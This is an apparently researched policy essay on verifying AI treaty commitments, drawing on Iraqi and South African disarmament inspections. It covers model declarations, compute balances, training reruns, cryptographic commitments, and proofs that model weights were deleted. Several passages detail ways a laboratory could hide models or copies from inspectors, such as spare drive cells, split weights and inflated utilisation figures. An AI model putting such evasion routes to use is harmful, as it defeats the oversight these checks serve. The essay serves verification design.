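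Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had secretly destroyed missiles, with no inspectors present. It said that it had also destroyed most of the documents. Even after that, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues*, Iraqis dug up components and destroyed them further to hide what the country had been able to make.

UNSCOM tried to reconstruct what had happened. Its clearest result, reported by UNSCOM (1999), concerned the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported:

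| What happened to the missiles, according to Iraq | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 |
| Used in tests and experiments | 69 |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 |
| Destroyed with inspectors present, 1991 | 48 |
| Destroyed in secret, 1991 | 85 |
| Total | 819 |

Iraq's own figures accounted for every imported missile. To check them, UNSCOM had delivery data and engine serial numbers from the country that sold Iraq the missiles. Inspectors dug up the remains of the 85 missiles Iraq had secretly destroyed and identified engines from 83 of them. Independent sources confirmed some of the firings in the war with Iran and nearly all of those in the Gulf War. In November 1997 UNSCOM's members accepted that 817 of the 819 imported missiles were accounted for.

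The rest of Iraq's accounts were much worse. UNSCOM could not verify that Iraq had destroyed seven of the missiles it had built itself, and inspectors could find no remains of about 50 conventional missile warheads. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and argued that the agent would have degraded long ago, but when inspectors tested shells of this type in 1998, the agent was still 94 to 97 percent pure. That year, inspectors also found a document showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which put the starting figure for the 1991 balance in doubt. Iraqi officials took the document away.

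VX, a nerve agent, was even harder to trace. Iraq first admitted only to laboratory research, then in 1996 to making 3.9 tonnes, all of which it said it had destroyed. It denied ever putting VX into weapons. One laboratory found traces of VX breakdown products on fragments of missile warheads. Iraq disputed this finding, and three laboratories then tested other fragments. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) reports that all three found a decontamination chemical, but only one found a possible trace of a nerve agent, not necessarily VX. These results gave inspectors reason to doubt Iraq's denial but could not show how much VX it had made or destroyed.

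Until July 1995, Iraq denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. Inspectors had visited Al Hakam, its main production plant, several times since 1991. They were suspicious, but their samples were negative and the plant's safety standards seemed too low for work with dangerous organisms. Purchase records exposed the programme because Iraq could not explain why it had imported so much of the material used to grow bacteria. UNMOVIC later warned that negative samples can easily lead to wrong conclusions.

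Hussein Kamal fled to Jordan in August 1995, and Iraq handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm. The documents showed that Iraq had misled UNSCOM for four years. UNSCOM had to revise its earlier conclusions that Iraq was complying, most of which it had reached by accepting Iraq's declarations.

In August 1998 the Iraqi government demanded that UNSCOM either prove Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had to supply the evidence because Iraq controlled it. This rule was reasonable given Iraq's record, but Iraq had destroyed much of the proof and might be unable to satisfy the rule even by telling the truth.

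A UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes was gone but that important questions remained, according to the Arms Control Association. By March 2003 UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix, had sorted about 100 open issues into 29 groups. *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (UN News, 2003) reports that Iraq was preparing that month to propose a way to measure how much VX and anthrax it had destroyed twelve years earlier. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that he needed credible accounts of the missing items, "or the proscribed items, if they exist".

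The United States and its allies invaded later that month. An American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, searched the country from May 2003 to September 2004. Charles Duelfer, who directed its final report, told the US Senate that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. But the group reported that Iraq had not adequately accounted for its VX. The searchers could not complete that accounting even with free access to an occupied country, although the stockpile that the gaps seemed to suggest no longer existed.

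### Why secret destruction was believed in one case and not the other

South Africa also destroyed its weapons without witnesses, and then destroyed most of the documents, so secrecy cannot explain the difference. But South Africa had removed all the uranium from its weapons before its inspection agreement took effect, whereas Iraq was under orders to destroy its weapons in front of inspectors. Iraq also kept changing its story. It first said that several missile launchers had been lost in the war with Iran, then that it had destroyed them in summer 1991, and finally that it had done so in October. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq coached the staff UNSCOM interviewed to support a false date for six years.

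Another large difference was that South Africa kept the uranium from the bombs it destroyed. Inspectors could weigh and analyse it, then compare it with the records. Iraq said it had destroyed all its VX, so inspectors had nothing to weigh.

In Iraq, the same inspectors, dealing with the same dishonest government, accounted for almost all the imported missiles but never for the VX nerve agent. The missiles had numbered engines that survived demolition, and a foreign supplier had its own list. Where the physical evidence and outside records were good enough, inspectors did not need to trust the government.

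Cooperation is harder to assess. South Africa opened every site the inspectors asked to see. North Korea offered the same access until inspectors chose two sites it did not want them to examine. An offer of access is weak evidence of cooperation until inspectors have used it at sites they chose. Even in South Africa, access did not reveal the shafts at Vastrap in 1992.

Trust probably influenced how inspectors treated the remaining gaps. The IAEA accepted that South Africa had no dismantling records for its first device, whereas UNSCOM kept the question of about 50 missing warheads open for years. The difference was partly technical, because the IAEA could trace the uranium from South Africa's devices. But it could not rule out every hidden component, and its members still had to decide how much doubt to accept. Governments also make such decisions on political grounds. In 1963, according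 to an article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the two countries never agreed on a full ban.

The three countries' experiences led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider rights to information and access, according to *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Inspectors in Iraq had even greater powers and could go anywhere at any time. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* cautions that these powers followed a military defeat and are unlikely to be a model for later agreements. The United States and China would have to grant access voluntarily, as South Africa did.

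They would also have much less to inspect. A material balance works because uranium cannot be in two places at once, so whatever leaves one account must appear in another. Copying a model does not reduce the original, and no sum of copies made and copies deleted has to come out at zero. The physical traces that helped inspectors in the 1990s are mostly absent too:

| Trace | What inspectors learned from it | Deleted model |
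| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium from dismantled bombs | The material had returned to the declared stock | Nothing remains to be weighed |
| Americium in plutonium | When North Korea had separated it | Data does not age, and its owner can change the date on a file |
| Isotopes in plutonium and waste | They came from different fuel | Copying produces no waste |
| Numbered engine parts | Iraq had destroyed 83 of 85 missiles | A shredded drive may have a serial number, but this does not show what was on it |
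| Chemical residue on warheads | Iraq's account of their contents was doubtful | A fully overwritten drive does not reveal its earlier contents |

Operating records, electricity data, suppliers' invoices and staff interviews have counterparts in an AI laboratory, and a later section applies them to the computing used for training. Inspectors in South Africa were able to check such records against the uranium, but after a model is deleted, inspectors would have only other records and the staff's accounts to check them against.

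## A first declaration of one laboratory's models, worked through

This example shows how much inspectors could learn from records, computing totals and staff when they have no physical material to weigh. Suppose a laboratory has to declare its models on the day an agreement enters into force, and the threshold is the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The laboratory has one cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, which it switched on 90 days ago. It has used the cluster to train a new model and to serve an older one to customers.

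### The entry for one model

The declaration has an entry for every over-threshold model. The entry for the new one might look like this:

| Item | What the laboratory declares |
| --- | --- |
| Training run | 80,000 chips for 66 days, with start and end dates |
| Compute | 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> weights × 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, with one trillion weights: 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| Checkpoints | 132 saved at 12-hour intervals; 12 kept and 120 deleted |
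| Derivatives | Four fine-tuned versions, one compressed version and one smaller distilled model |
| Hashes | One for each of the 19 files: the final model, 12 checkpoints and six derivatives |
| Storage | The cluster, a backup site in another city and a set of offline drives in a safe |
| Outside holders | A cloud company that serves the model, and a government agency with its own copy |
| Losses | A backup drive missing since an office move; an unexplained login to an engineer's account |

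The run passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under nine hours, so even the first checkpoint was over the threshold. The laboratory also has to list the 120 deleted checkpoints, because each was itself a model and someone may have copied it before it was deleted.

The inventory lists the places and organisations that hold the files, because counting individual copies would be impractical. If 20,000 chips serve a model in groups of 16, there are 1,250 copies in memory at once, and the number changes whenever a server restarts.

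A laboratory might prefer to leave lost copies out of its declaration, because reporting them is embarrassing and could expose it to lawsuits. But inspectors have more reason to believe a loss reported on the first day than one the laboratory mentions only when they ask about a missing copy.

Published proposals for declarations focus on computing. Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare their large clusters and what they used them for, including the weights, data and code, with technical protections to keep these confidential. An inventory for a deletion clause would also have to list the storage sites and outside holders.

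### What a hash proves

The laboratory computes the hashes with a public function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. When inspectors later watch a deletion or seal a vault, they can hash the file and compare the result with the declaration. If the hashes match, the file is the declared one, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The match does not show how the laboratory trained the model, whether it has a better one, or how many other copies exist.

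Inspectors who searched every drive for the 19 declared hashes would find forgotten copies, but probably none that anyone had tried to hide, because changing even one weight changes the hash.

A hash can also commit the laboratory to a declaration that it has not yet shown to anyone. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes such a scheme for North Korea, which might fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would serve as a target list. The state adds a random number to each entry, so that outsiders cannot test guesses about its contents, and hashes the result. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left. Publishing this last hash commits the state to every entry. To reveal one entry, the state shows its text and the few other hashes needed to recompute the published one.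 For the 19 files, five hashes would be enough, and they would reveal nothing about the other entries.

The scheme also helps inspectors check whether a declaration is complete. It has a slot for each of 151,200 points on a map of North Korea, and nearly all the slots are empty. If the United States suspects a site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens that slot. An empty slot leads to a special inspection. Inspectors could ask about a data centre in the same way. But Philippe and colleagues assume that the state has agreed not to move items between sites and that satellites could monitor such movements, and satellites cannot detect a model being sent to another building.

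A later design, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), chains each new commitment about a warhead to the previous one, so inspectors can follow the warhead over time. It also combines American and Russian hash functions, so neither country has to trust the other's standard. A model registry could use such chains to record transfers and deletions, though only those the models' owner reported.

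### Accounting for the chips

To test whether the laboratory has left out an entire model, inspectors can ask what its chips were doing. An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If utilisation, the share of this peak speed that goes into useful work, averages 40 percent, then over 90 days, or 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, the cluster delivers:

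100,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The laboratory accounts for this as follows:

| Use | Compute (10<sup>25</sup> FLOP) | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training run | 18.0 | Checkpoints, data and training logs |
| Post-training and derivatives | 2.0 | The resulting files and their logs |
| Failed runs | 2.5 | Error reports and partial checkpoints |
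| Experiments | 2.5 | Code and results |
| Serving the older model | 4.3 | Customers' bills |
| Unexplained | 1.5 | None |
| Total | 30.8 | Number of chips and electricity use |

Declared work accounts for 95 percent of the total. The missing 5 percent could cover about fifteen training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but not a second model as large as the main one, which took twelve times as much compute as is missing. The compute balance is therefore much better at ruling out a hidden frontier model than a smaller one. It can't reveal hidden copies at all, since copying a file takes almost no computation.

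Even the 5 percent depends on the estimate of utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. If the cluster averaged 45 percent, it delivered another 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough for 38 more runs at the threshold.

One method they suggest is to assume that the laboratory worked efficiently and see how many chip-hours are left over. At 40 percent utilisation, the main run takes 126 million chip-hours. Inspectors who believe that a good team would reach 50 percent allow only 101 million. The laboratory then has to explain the other 25 million, enough for 45 runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, although it may just have written slow software. To avoid such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest helping the laboratory improve its software. In an agreement between rivals, that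 would mean giving technology to the other side.

Inspectors could also estimate computation from electricity use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this method among its monitoring options but describes the resulting FLOP figures as approximate. The energy used per operation varies with the type of work and chip temperature. Training software also often repeats calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the formula for the model's training compute includes.

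More precise methods use a power sensor on each server or chip. Nobody would have installed these before the agreement, so for those 90 days inspectors might have only the electricity bill for the whole site, including cooling. Inspectors could monitor later work much more closely than the work that produced the existing models.

### Failed runs, experiments and inference

A laboratory could hide a successful run by calling it a failure. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) describes real failures in the development of the speech model Moshi. Failed runs took about a tenth of the development compute, as did ablation studies, in which researchers change or remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. The table above uses the same proportions. Of Moshi's 1,472 failed runs, only four used more than one GPU-year, or one chip working for a year. A GPU-year on an H100 at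 40 percent utilisation is about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the threshold.

If runs at other laboratories fail in similar ways, inspectors could examine the few large failures individually and check only a sample of the rest. But Moshi is a single project and much smaller than a frontier model. On the hypothetical cluster, a run that used every chip would cross the threshold in seven hours, so one that crashed on its second day could leave behind an over-threshold model. The laboratory should therefore declare checkpoints from failed runs too.

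Checking only large runs would also miss much of the post-training. In the Moshi project, 60 percent of post-training compute came from runs of less than one GPU-year. A laboratory could split an undeclared project into similarly small runs, so inspectors would have to trace which runs continued from the same checkpoint.

Inference is harder to check because most of it produces no model. Serving a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, so the declared 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP corresponds to about 21 trillion tokens if the older model also has one trillion weights. Inspectors can check part of this against customers' bills, but the laboratory's own researchers and software agents use the model without being billed. If the laboratory claimed that inference ran at 30 percent utilisation when it really ran at 40, it could free enough chip-hours for 14 runs of 10<sup>24</sup>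 FLOP.

Baker and colleagues discuss other ways a laboratory could inflate the figures, such as claiming to have processed the same requests more often than it did, or padding the code it submits with calculations that the chips never performed. They consider padding the hardest of these tricks to counter. Inspectors could search for duplicate requests and examine the code for padding.

The laboratory may also have used chips outside its own cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that software that recognises training by its pattern of computer use becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several providers. Inspectors would need the providers' records to find such a run, and some providers may be in countries outside the agreement.

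They might not even know which providers to ask. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. These 4.5 million chips would fill 45 clusters the size of the laboratory's. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to be covered by an agreement only once their owners declare them. The accounts for models would therefore depend on an earlier declaration of chips that could itself be incomplete.

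### Repeating part of the training

The balance is reliable only if the laboratory declares its runs accurately. If it claims that its main run took 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when the run took half that, it could have used the other half for undeclared work. Inspectors can test the claim by repeating part of the run. They start from one checkpoint, train on the declared data in the declared order, and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The match need not be exact, because small rounding differences between chips accumulate.

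*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) developed this idea and set the standard that a fake is a serious problem if producing it takes less computation than honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described forgeries that could pass the test. For example, an attacker who already has the final weights can construct artificial data and intermediate checkpoints that keep each step within the verifier's tolerance.

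*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) reported that the reruns, combined with further checks, caught all the attacks then published. One check looks for sudden jumps between checkpoints. Another relies on the model fitting data it has just seen slightly better than other data. The starting weights and data order are random and the laboratory can't choose them, which makes a forgery much harder to prepare in advance.

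Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, according to Baker and colleagues. A random data order also does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes. Inspectors would have to impose the order before training, so they cannot use it for a first declaration, which covers models that are already finished. The laboratory can hash its training data now, which prevents it from presenting different data later, but the hash does not show that the data was harmless. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) notes that its own hash-based method guarantees only that the training used the data provided.

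Reruns of the main model would also take a lot of compute. Repeating one 12-hour segment takes 80,000 chips for 12 hours, or 1,000 chips for 40 days. If 5 percent of the segments were false, inspectors would need to sample about 60 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one, since 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95. Rerunning those 60 would take almost half as much compute as the original run. Each test would take much less compute with checkpoints saved every few minutes, but the laboratory would have needed to save them during the original run.

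The laboratory has also deleted 120 of its 132 checkpoints, which it may have done innocently to save space. If the 12 it kept are evenly spaced, repeating the training between one and the next would take 1,000 chips more than a year. Any agreement to delete the remaining checkpoints should therefore wait until inspectors have finished with them.

The two sides would need to run these tests on a computer they both trust, since a rerun uses the weights, the code and the training data. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and secure a small cluster, while the laboratory's side controls what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order" and estimate that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research. Nevertheless, four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form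 of cryptographic proof of training, and three include reruns.

### Logs, code and staff

Ordinary records may reveal an omission with less work. A fine-tuning script usually names the checkpoint it starts from, and researchers often compare a new model with earlier ones in tables of test results. If inspectors sample these files and find a name that isn't in the declaration, they can ask what it refers to. Backup software and storage accounts may also show that someone made a two-terabyte file on a date for which the laboratory has declared no model. Falsifying all of these records consistently would be hard, as with South Africa's plant records.

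Network logs are less helpful for finding copies that have left the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token it streams to a customer. If half of the laboratory's 21 trillion tokens were answers, the packaging would total about 2,100 terabytes in 90 days. Sending out a copy of the new model would add only about 0.1 percent to this traffic, so inspectors could not tell from the volume whether one had left.

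Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash and timestamp everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later select hashes at random, and the laboratory would have to produce the original data for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one with 96 percent probability. A party could lower the odds of detection by sending the weights more slowly. The method also requires guards or cameras to make sure that no data leaves the building unchecked through another cable or on an engineer's hard disk. The device exists only as a design, although its inventors expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would cover only traffic sent after it was installed.

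Employees could tell inspectors about earlier events. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest that employees regularly visit an office the inspectors control, all for the same length of time so that whistleblowers do not stand out. Employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work there. The engineer who manages the laboratory's backups, for instance, would know whether it had kept 12 checkpoints or 40.

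Such programmes could start soon, since they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal people and told them only what they needed to know. They are also better suited to finding an undeclared model than an extra copy, because training a model normally takes a large team.

### Secrets, thieves and the cut-off date

An honest laboratory would still have good reasons to dislike the declaration. Competitors can learn from the compute table how much compute the laboratory uses for experiments, and from the list of failed runs which ideas to avoid. Thieves can use the list of storage sites and outside holders to look for the weakest security, which may be at the government agency rather than the laboratory.

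Revealing entries one at a time, as Philippe and colleagues propose, would reduce these risks, but it would cause delay because inspectors cannot check the compute balance while most of its rows are hidden. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* adds zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that hidden figures obey a rule without revealing them. A laboratory could use one to prove that its rows add up to the declared total, but the rows might still be false. Inspectors would eventually have to see the underlying evidence, preferably inside a jointly secured facility.

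The clause also affects what parties declare. An exemption like the MIRI draft's encourages a rush to train before the cut-off date, which could produce many models or one very large one. In its 90 days, the hypothetical cluster could have trained about 300 models just above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the clause requires deletion, the laboratory instead has a reason to leave models out of the declaration.

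Governments could reduce both problems by asking for a hash of the declaration early, for example on the day they announce negotiations. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, looked for ways to encourage such early steps because most states are reluctant to declare their warheads. For AI models, an early hash has the further advantage that it can't be backdated. If the declaration includes the hash of every model file, a model that isn't in it gets no exemption, whatever date its file carries. And if negotiators have not yet decided whether to exempt or destroy existing models, a laboratory does not know whether it would gain by listing too many or too few.

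This would be hard on a laboratory that was halfway through a training run on that day. It could commit to its latest checkpoint but would lose the exemption for everything it trained afterwards. A government that expected the talks to end in deletion could also leave its best model out from the start, and the hash would not reveal this.

Honest laboratories will make mistakes as well, such as forgetting a backup or a fine-tuned version that a former employee made. A period for correcting the declaration without penalty would encourage them to report these mistakes. But if it continued after inspections began, a dishonest party could wait to see what the inspectors suspected and admit only that. It would be safer to end the period before the first inspection and treat later corrections as possible violations, even though some will be innocent.

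## Wiping a data centre in front of inspectors: what can and cannot be proven

Suppose the laboratory has declared its 19 files and agreed to delete them. No message it sends inspectors, such as a signed log or the answer to a mathematical puzzle, can prove that it has destroyed the weights, because it could produce the same message without destroying them.

### Why no message can prove deletion

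The argument takes four steps:

1. An honest laboratory deletes every copy of the weights, then follows some procedure to answer the inspectors' questions.
2. A dishonest laboratory first copies the weights to a drive the inspectors do not know about. It then deletes the other copies and follows the same procedure.
3. The procedure needs nothing that the dishonest laboratory lacks, and the hidden drive plays no part in it. Both laboratories therefore send the same answers, equally fast, and with the same probabilities if the procedure involves chance.
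4. The inspectors judge by the answers alone. A test that passes the honest laboratory 99 percent of the time also passes the dishonest one 99 percent of the time.

More questions or stronger cryptography would not help, because a party with an extra copy can do anything that a party without one can do. Cryptographers regard this as settled for ordinary ("classical") data. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) says it "seems hopeless" to force an untrusted device to delete such data, and *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) explains that this is because nobody can detect copying. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares an encrypted file with a locked safe. Someone who hands back the file may have kept an identical copy, whereas handing back the safe means giving up its contents.

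The argument depends on two assumptions, both in step 2. The laboratory must be able to copy the weights, and it must have somewhere to store the copy, either in the building or at another site connected by a network.

### Data that nobody can copy

The first assumption fails for quantum data, because the laws of physics generally prevent anyone from copying an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam use this to build an encryption scheme in which the recipient can prove deletion.

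The sender stores random bits in qubits, which can be single particles of light. She encodes each bit in one of two ways and keeps her choice secret. A recipient who measures a qubit in the matching way gets the bit. If he measures it the other way, he gets a random result and destroys the original. The sender uses the bits she encoded the first way to scramble her message and keeps the rest as a check.

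To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit the second way and sends the results to the sender, who compares them with her check bits. Since the recipient can't tell the two groups apart, he can pass reliably only by measuring nearly all the qubits the second way, which destroys the bits he would need to unscramble the message. Each check qubit he measures the wrong way exposes him half the time, so if he measures 20 of them that way, his chance of passing is 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million. Once he has deleted the message, he can't read it even if the sender publishes the key.

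In this scheme, the sender must withhold the key until she has the results, because a recipient who had it earlier could read the message and still produce a valid proof. She must also guard against a recipient who reads only a few qubits. In a simpler scheme that Coiteux-Roy and Wolf analyse, a recipient who reads just one qubit learns one bit of the message and will usually pass the check. Broadbent and Islam combine many bits with a hash function, so that knowing only a few of them is useless.

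None of this helps with a model that already exists, because its weights are stored as ordinary bits. Even for a future model, someone would have to decrypt the weights to run them on ordinary chips, and could copy them at that point. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) extended certified deletion to homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, but this would require a quantum computer large enough to hold the model.

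A two-terabyte model has 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. Earlier schemes that met the standard definition of security without idealised assumptions needed more qubits per bit as the desired level of security rose. At a common level of 128, a model of this size would need on the order of 10<sup>15</sup> qubits. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the requirement for many kinds of encryption to little more than one qubit per bit, which still means about 16 trillion qubits. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) studies senders who have only ordinary computers. Because the recipient can keep a record of such a sender's messages, the paper considers the strongest form of security unlikely to be achievable.

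### Filling the memory

For ordinary data, inspectors have to work on the second assumption and leave no room for a copy. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) presents a way to do this for small devices such as wireless sensors, in order to remove malicious software without having to find it first.

In the basic version, the verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device stores them and sends them back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it had no space for anything else.

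Sending everything back is slow, so in a second version the device returns only a short fingerprint of the data. Perito and Tsudik use a fingerprint that depends on a key, and make the last few random bits the key. The device can't start computing the fingerprint until the key arrives, so it has to store all the earlier bits. With an ordinary hash, it could do the computation as the data arrived, without storing the data.

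A device of capacity C that holds n random bits has at most about C − n bits left for other data. The random bits can take 2<sup>n</sup> different values, but a memory of M bits can distinguish only 2<sup>M</sup>, so a device that sets aside only M bits for the random data can reproduce all of it with a probability of at most 2<sup>M−n</sup>. That is at most one in 1,024 if the device is 10 bits short, and about one in 10<sup>30</sup> if it is 100 bits short. The C − n limit is approximate because a device that is a few bits short could still succeed by chance, and because the erasure program itself occupies some working memory.

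The method took a minute or two on the sensor that Perito and Tsudik tested, which had 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took 59 seconds, and computing the fingerprint took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the function. AI equipment has far more memory but also faster connections:

| What inspectors fill | Speed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The memory of one H100 chip, 80 gigabytes | 100 gigabits per second | 80 × 8 / 100 = 6.4 seconds |
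| The storage of a data centre, 100 petabytes | 1 terabyte per second | 10<sup>17</sup> / 10<sup>12</sup> = 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours |

Inspectors could generate the 100-petabyte stream from a secret key instead of bringing the data with them, and later regenerate any part they wanted to check. The stream would look random to anyone without the key.

They would not have to check all of it either. Perito and Tsudik consider a device with 5,120 blocks of memory, 1 percent of which still hold malicious code. Checking 512 blocks at random would detect this with a probability of 1 − 0.99<sup>512</sup>, or 99.4 percent (they print 99.94, apparently by mistake). A two-terabyte model would displace one fifty-thousandth of the random data in a 100-petabyte data centre, so inspectors would have to check about 150,000 blocks for a 95 percent chance of detecting it. That is still a tiny part of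 the total if the blocks are small.

All the storage must be full at the same time. If inspectors filled one hall on Monday and another on Tuesday, staff could move the model into the first hall overnight. The inspectors should also choose which blocks to check only after the filling ends, so that nobody knows which parts of the random data are safe to discard.

### From sensors to servers

Later researchers tried to shorten the transmission. *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2010) presents functions that a device cannot compute with less than a set amount of storage. The verifier then sends only a short starting value, and the device generates the data that fills its storage.

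However, according to a survey in Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, this method's computing time grows with the square of the memory size. That makes it too slow for a data centre. A faster variant from 2014 guarantees the erasure of only one thirty-second of the memory.

Gil-Pons and his co-authors also ran seven protocols on three small microcontrollers, with a laptop as the verifier. With the fastest hash function for each case, the protocols took between 1.3 and 31 seconds to erase 2 to 8 kilobytes and prove it. No protocol was best in every setting.

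These results provide little evidence about AI servers, since one H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, ten million times the 8 kilobytes tested. The experiments also covered only a fixed part of each device's memory. The largest device had 88 kilobytes for data, and the researchers filled no more than 8 because going further risked overwriting the running program. On a server, inspectors would similarly have to leave the operating system, drivers and other software in place or replace them with their own.

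Three of the protocols guaranteed that they had erased 90 percent of the memory, with a 0.1 percent chance of error. That may be enough to disable malicious software on a sensor, but in a data centre with 100 petabytes of storage, the remaining 10 percent could hold 5,000 copies of a two-terabyte model.

Those three protocols come from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024), which addresses the other weakness, outside help. According to the paper, a device can trivially defeat the earlier protocols if it can ask another computer for the answers. In the new protocols, the verifier requests random blocks of the data and times each reply, so that a distant helper would answer too late.

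Timing would be a weak defence on hard disks, because even a disk that holds the data may need 10 milliseconds to find a block, and a signal in optical fibre can travel 1,000 kilometres and back in that time. Unplugging the network cables would be more effective.

Timing also cannot rule out a copy of the model stored elsewhere. In the proofs by Bursuc and colleagues, the distant helper has unlimited memory. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a clean sensor, because malicious software that has moved to another computer is no longer on the sensor. But a helper with room for two terabytes of random data could keep the model. Unplugging the cables during the test cannot undo a transfer made the month before.

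The guarantee that memory has been erased is brief. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as secure if, at some step in the protocol, the device's whole writable memory matches the verifier's data. After that step, staff could reload the model from another drive.

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 survey includes a device that might extend the guarantee. A secure processor beside each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory, and an enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They think one version could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. Inspectors might use the device to confirm that a chip still held the random data, or that nobody had loaded the old model since, but it would not monitor the drives.

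### Two terabytes that nobody declared

The bound of C − n is only as accurate as the inspectors' figure for C. Suppose a data centre declares 100 petabytes of storage but has 100.002, an error of 0.002 percent. Inspectors fill the declared storage and every check succeeds, but two terabytes remain for the model.

Inspectors could easily overlook enough storage to hold a model. Solid-state drives contain spare memory cells that replace worn ones, and the attached computer cannot address these spares. If they made up 7 percent of the storage in a 100-petabyte data centre, they would hold 7 petabytes. A party that could modify the drives' internal software could store the model there, and the drives would still report their normal capacity.

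Opening a sample of drives would not solve this, because sampling works well only when cheating is widespread. If one of a data centre's 5,000 drives has been altered, inspectors would have to open 4,750 of them for a 95 percent chance of including the right one.

A model can also be split across servers. At eight chips per server, the laboratory's 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers, so a two-terabyte model comes to only 160 megabytes per server. Many servers have a small management computer with its own flash memory, in some cases several gigabytes, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

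The laboratory is also entitled to keep some data. A commercial data centre may store medical records or company accounts for its customers, often encrypted with keys that only the customers have. If 10 petabytes of this data stay in place, inspectors can fill at most 90 of the site's 100 petabytes. If staff move the data elsewhere first, they could move the encrypted weights with it, since encrypted files look much alike. A site that the laboratory used only for its own models would be easier to wipe, but the laboratory would have had to set it up that way years earlier.

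### Shredding the drives

When inspectors are present, destroying the drives is often better than testing them. Shredding a drive destroys its spare cells along with the rest, so nobody has to know its true capacity.

Some old data might also still be recoverable after a drive is filled. Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish memory-filling protocols from permanent data destruction, which has to withstand advanced forensic techniques. Guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out three levels of permanent data destruction. Clearing means overwriting a drive through its normal connection. Purging is meant to defeat recovery in a laboratory, for example by exposing a magnetic disk to a strong magnetic field, although this does not work on flash memory. Destruction makes the drive itself unusable. The US National Security Agency calls for solid-state drives with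 classified data to be reduced to particles of about 2 millimetres.

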